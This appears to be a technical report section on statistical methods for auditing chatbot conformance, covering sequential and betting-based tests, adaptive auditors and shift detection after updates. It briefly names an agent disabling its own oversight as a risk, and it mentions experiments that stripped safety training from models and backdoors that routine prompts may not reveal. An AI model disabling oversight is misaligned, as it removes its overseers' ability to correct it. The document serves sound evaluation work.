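Most clauses don't need to be tested for very rare violations. If a chatbot uses the wrong tone in one answer in a thousand, hardly anyone is harmed, and a few thousand prompts are enough to check that the rate is no higher. Further testing of style would be more useful if it covered more languages or longer conversations.

A single violation of an absolute prohibition may do serious harm. Examples of such prohibitions are rules against helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties and against an agent disabling its own oversight. For the weapons rule, the worst-query risk matters most, because an attacker who finds a promising prompt can keep resending it. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% looks safe in a single trial, but 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. For an agent that might disable its oversight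 without any encouragement from the user, the aggregate risk matters more, because small probabilities add up over millions of ordinary tasks.

A developer can't use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more to certify that a system violates such a clause less than once per million answers. But if the forecast predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will elicit a forbidden answer 2% of the time, the developer has good reason to investigate before release, even though every prompt in the test passed.

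## Tests that adapt, stop early or repeat after updates

Testers usually watch the results come in, stop when the answer seems clear, write more prompts like the ones that caused violations, and test again after an update. These habits can save a lot of money, but ordinary p-values and confidence intervals assume that the tester fixed the plan in advance.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose a chatbot conforms exactly 95% of the time, which is its target, and a tester sends it 50 prompts. If the tester counts the violations once, at the end, they need at least 6 to report a failure at the 5% significance level, and the chance of a false alarm is 3.8%. If the tester instead recalculates the p-value after every answer and reports a failure as soon as it is 0.05 or lower, the chance of a false alarm within 50 prompts rises to 14.5%. A violation on the first prompt is then enough to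 report a failure, as are two in the first 7 prompts, three in the first 16 or four in the first 28. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

A developer who keeps extending a failed zero-failure test benefits from the same mistake. For a 95% compliance target, the pass marks are no violations in 59 prompts, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 and four in 181. If the developer checks all five in turn, a chatbot that complies exactly 95% of the time has an 11.7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

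In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials in which testers fix the number of looks at the data in advance and apply a stricter significance level at each one. Five equally spaced looks at the 5% level give an overall false-alarm rate of about 14%, and lowering the level at each look to about 1.6% brings it back to 5%. On stored results for 206 vision-language models, stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost.

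*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that also stops a test when an estimate is precise enough. In nine settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed no score by more than 2.2 points. A Bayesian interval means the same thing whatever made the tester stop, but it still depends on the prior. A test can also stop before a rare event has appeared, so the tool stops less readily when the success rate is below 1%. It lacks this safeguard for rates near 100%, such as a chatbot's 99.9% conformance rate, so conformance testers should count violations as the "successes".

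### Following up on failures

Choosing prompts because similar ones failed is a sensible way to find faults, but it biases the measured conformance rate. For example, a chatbot might conform on 98.9% of its traffic but on only 70% of hard prompts. A tester sends 100 random prompts, sees one violation on a hard prompt, and writes 100 more like it. About 30 of those will also cause violations, so the conformance rate over all 200 prompts will be about 84.5%, a figure that depends mostly on how many follow-ups the tester chose to write.

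Retrying failures has the opposite effect. If every answer has a 10% chance of violating the clause and testers retry each failed prompt once, the measured violation rate is 1%.

Testers can still estimate an average from adaptively chosen prompts if they select each prompt at random with known probabilities. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a fixed pool of prompts. It gives every remaining prompt at least a minimum chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the unequal chances, as in importance sampling. It also uses a cheaper model to predict the results for prompts it hasn't evaluated, and corrects the predictions as real results arrive. *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated prompts than the comparison methods.

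Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that plain random sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules for selecting questions. Such rules can do poorly when their predictions are wrong or when they give some questions a very small chance of selection.

### Betting against a hypothesis

A newer family of methods lets a tester check the results after every answer and stop at any time. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money should not grow much. A large total is therefore evidence that the null is false.

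Take the null hypothesis that a chatbot conforms at least 95% of the time, and bet on an alternative of 80%. Each verdict multiplies the tester's wealth by its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the null:

$$\text{violation: } \frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{conforming answer: } \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.84$$

If the true rate is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is $0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the tester loses money on average.

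The tester rejects the null when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the null is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the false-alarm rate over the whole test is at most 5%, however often the tester looks. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a tester who always quit at 20 would finish with more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with 1 unit. Statisticians call a wealth process with this guarantee an e-process.

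Three violations at the start raise the wealth to 64, so the tester can reject conformance after three prompts. Two violations raise it only to 16, which is below the threshold of 20. If 20 conforming answers come first, the wealth falls to 0.03, and it then takes five violations in a row to reach the threshold.

The choice of alternative can't affect the false-alarm rate, but it strongly affects power. If the chatbot's true rate is 80%, the bet takes roughly 25 prompts on average. If the true rate is 90%, the chatbot violates the clause twice as often as promised, yet the wealth tends to shrink and would never reach 20 in roughly 40% of tests. With a bet on 90%, the wealth would eventually reach 20, after roughly 160 prompts on average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the general point that a valid e-process can have no power at all.

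To support conformance, the tester reverses the null and bets that the rate is above 95%. With an alternative of 99%, a conforming answer multiplies the wealth by $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.042$, and reaching 20 takes

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 72.6$$

or 73 straight conforming answers. The fixed zero-failure test needs only 59. The extra 14 buy the freedom to look at any time and to continue after a violation, which divides the wealth by five and costs about 39 further conforming answers. (A bet on an alternative of 100% would also reach 20 after 59 answers, but a single violation would reduce the wealth to zero for good.)

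The same idea produces intervals that stay valid under constant monitoring. The tester runs a separate bet against every possible conformance rate and drops a rate once the wealth from its bet reaches 20. Hsu and Shekhar build these "confidence sequences" for language models. A tester can also multiply evidence from different times, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), and so continue an earlier test with fresh prompts.

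Betting tests can still reject conformance too often when the tester repeats prompts. Suppose a chatbot always violates the clause on one prompt in 20 and never on the others, and the tester sends each prompt three times. One bad prompt among the first three is then enough to reject conformance, which happens 14% of the time even though the chatbot's overall violation rate is exactly on target.

### Wald's test

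Multiplying evidence after each observation goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945. Wald's test uses the same ratio but has two boundaries. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the tester reports a failure when the ratio reaches $0.90/0.05 = 18$ and accepts the null when it falls to $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$.

A sequential test can need far fewer trials than a fixed one. In the NIST handbook's factory example, a fixed test needed 102 items for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in defects from 10% to 20%. By Wald's formulas, a sequential test needs about 54 on average if the true rate is either 10% or 20%. It needs more for rates in between, up to about 80 on average. *AgentAssay* works through the same case and reports 52 trials for the good system and 34 for the bad one, but applying its own method gives about 54 for both.

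In the bet on 80% against 95%, 14 conforming answers in a row are enough to cross Wald's lower boundary and accept the null. This means that the data fit 95% much better than 80%, but not that the chatbot meets its target. A chatbot with a true rate of 90% would give 14 conforming answers in a row 23% of the time.

### The model's claim and the auditor's claim

An audit can't establish an average if the auditor is free to choose every prompt based on earlier results. For such audits, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues propose testing two other hypotheses at once.

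The "model's null" is that no sizeable group of prompts (at least 5% of all prompts in the experiments) falls below the target. The auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a prompt from it at random, and bets that the answer will be bad. If the auditor's wealth reaches 20, the auditor has shown that a failing group exists, even without identifying exactly which prompts belong to it.

The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that, at some point within a budget of $m$ prompts, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups that are below the target. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the system has passed this audit.

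Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null at the 5% level can have more than 5% power before the budget is spent. Two audits with a budget of 40 prompts could make the same choices for the first 39, after which the first finds a failing group and the second never does. Their results look alike until prompt 40, so any test that often passed the second audit early would wrongly pass the first just as often. The auditor therefore starts a new bet when the budget runs out, this time on good answers. With a target of 95% and an alternative of 99%, passing would then take at least 73 conforming answers.

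Passing an audit means little if the auditor searches poorly. An auditor who only asks a chatbot polite, direct questions will miss its problems, and the correct conclusion from the test is that this strategy doesn't find any. That result applies to the whole system only if the strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually when one exists. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues show that some learning strategies have this property in the long run, but a real audit ends after a finite number of prompts.

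#### Two experiments

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. Biology and physics always met the target of 85% accuracy. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% in the three faulty versions and 92–96% in the version with no fault. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated every setting 100 times.

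They compared fixed sampling plans with an adaptive auditor, a small neural network that learned from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong. The adaptive auditor found the fault far more often. The best betting method also estimated how bad the failing group was, and spread its stakes over many possible starting times in case the auditor took a while to find that group. An auditor that knew about the chemistry fault from the start sometimes needed only 15 to 25 questions.

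The fixed plans often passed the faulty systems. When there was no fault, every method usually passed the system, but audits with the adaptive auditor took longer because it was better at finding the questions the system handled worst. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the experiment gives limited evidence about faults in much smaller groups of questions.

The second experiment used a real language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. People had annotated 81 notes for each of 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement by category ranged from 58%, for flagging high-priority patients, to 100%. It was 79% for mental health needs.

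The target was 83%, so an audit of the average would have passed the pipeline even though 11 of the 28 categories fell short. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84), helped by the category definitions in its input. The same betting method again had the most power among the adaptive tests. These results are encouraging for conformance testing, where a system with a good average can also handle a particular clause or group of users badly.

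### Detecting a shift after an update

An auditor who has already tested a system may only want to know whether its behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues designed a betting test for this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (ICLR, 2025). To run it, the auditor only needs to send prompts and read answers.

The auditor sends each prompt to the old and the new version, and a scoring program gives both answers a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. A small neural network $\phi$ bets on how the two scores will differ. The wealth is multiplied by

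$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $b$ is the old version's score, $b'$ is the new version's, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The network then learns from the new results before the next bet. If the versions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Because the network uses the whole distribution of scores, it can detect a change that leaves the average the same, such as more very bad answers balanced by more very good ones. With pass-or-fail verdicts, only the conformance rate can change, so the distance that $\varepsilon$ limits is proportional to the difference between the two rates. An auditor could then derive $\varepsilon$ from a margin in percentage points.

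In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved each model at ten stages of the process. They ran 48 tests per stage, with up to 2,000 prompts each and no tolerance for change. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest shifts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger ones. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

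Richter and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, and toxicity rose in all five resulting models. The most toxic model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With a tolerance just large enough to ignore a change in sampling settings, the test flagged all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. These results are a good reason to retest clauses that an update wasn't meant to affect.

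In a third experiment, the test detected within 100 prompts that a different model translated better than Llama 3. An alarm therefore means that behaviour has changed, and the auditor still has to check whether it has become worse. Richter and colleagues suggest using the test to decide when a full evaluation is worthwhile. They also warn that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

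### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A tester who has to choose between "pass" and "fail" must give weak evidence a name it doesn't deserve. *AgentAssay*, a technical report by a single author, adds a third verdict. A system passes if its whole Wilson interval is at or above the target, fails if the whole interval is below, and is otherwise inconclusive. In its example, the target is 85% and 90% of the answers conform:

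| Trials | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Three-way verdicts also resolve the dispute over who bears the burden of proof. With 200 prompts and a 95% target, at most 4 violations prove conformance and at least 16 prove failure. Anything between is inconclusive:

| True conformance rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
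|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.1% | 67% | 33% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 93% | 4% |
| 98% | 63% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The chatbot at 93% no longer passes two times in three because the tester couldn't prove that it fails.

Someone still has to decide what happens after an inconclusive verdict. A release rule that treats it as a pass counts a lack of evidence as compliance. The natural response is to run more trials, but a tester who goes from 50 to 100 to 200 until the verdict changes is peeking, which a confidence sequence allows for and a Wilson interval doesn't.

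The Clopper–Pearson interval is again the safer choice for verdicts in very small tests. If one of three answers violates the clause, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 93.9%, so the verdict under the rule is a failure against a 95% target. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 99.2%, which makes the verdict inconclusive.

*AgentAssay* has a separate rule for regressions, meaning updates that make a system worse. An update passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough power. As Hoenig and Heisey showed, that combination doesn't rule out a harmful drop, and a non-inferiority test would be better. Wald's test took 22 trials instead of 100, but this was an easy case because every agent succeeded in every trial. The headline figure of 86% power is for detecting changes in features such as answer length and the steps an agent takes. No agent's pass rate fell during the experiments,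 so they don't show how well the method detects falling conformance.

### When a result expires

A measured conformance rate lapses when the deployed system, the clause, the prompt distribution or the judge changes, although testers can often reuse part of the work:

| What changes | What testers can keep | What they need to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model, system prompt, tools or filters | Prompts and rubrics | Answers and grades |
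| Wording of a clause | Relevant prompts and stored answers | Rubrics and grades |
| A new clause | Nothing for that clause | The whole test of that clause |
| Judge | Prompts and stored answers | Grades and the check against human labels |
| How people use the product | Rates for each kind of prompt | Weights, and tests of any new kind of use |

After OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, for example, testers could regrade stored answers against a reworded rule if the model had not changed. If OpenAI had also retrained the model on the new text, testers would need new answers as well.

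Providers sometimes update a model without notice. *AgentAssay* opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because of such an update. An update can also arrive during a test. If a chatbot then conforms on 98% of the first 100 prompts and 90% of the next 100, the overall rate of 94% describes neither version. Testers should record the date and model version with every answer, and send the prompts in random order so that a change over time doesn't look like a difference between clauses.

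Frequent retesting makes errors more likely. If a system stays exactly on target and has a 5% risk of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Developers can also test until something passes. If a developer builds ten candidate versions that all conform exactly 95% of the time and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly indicate a rate above 95%. A report on that version would look sound if it left out the other nine.
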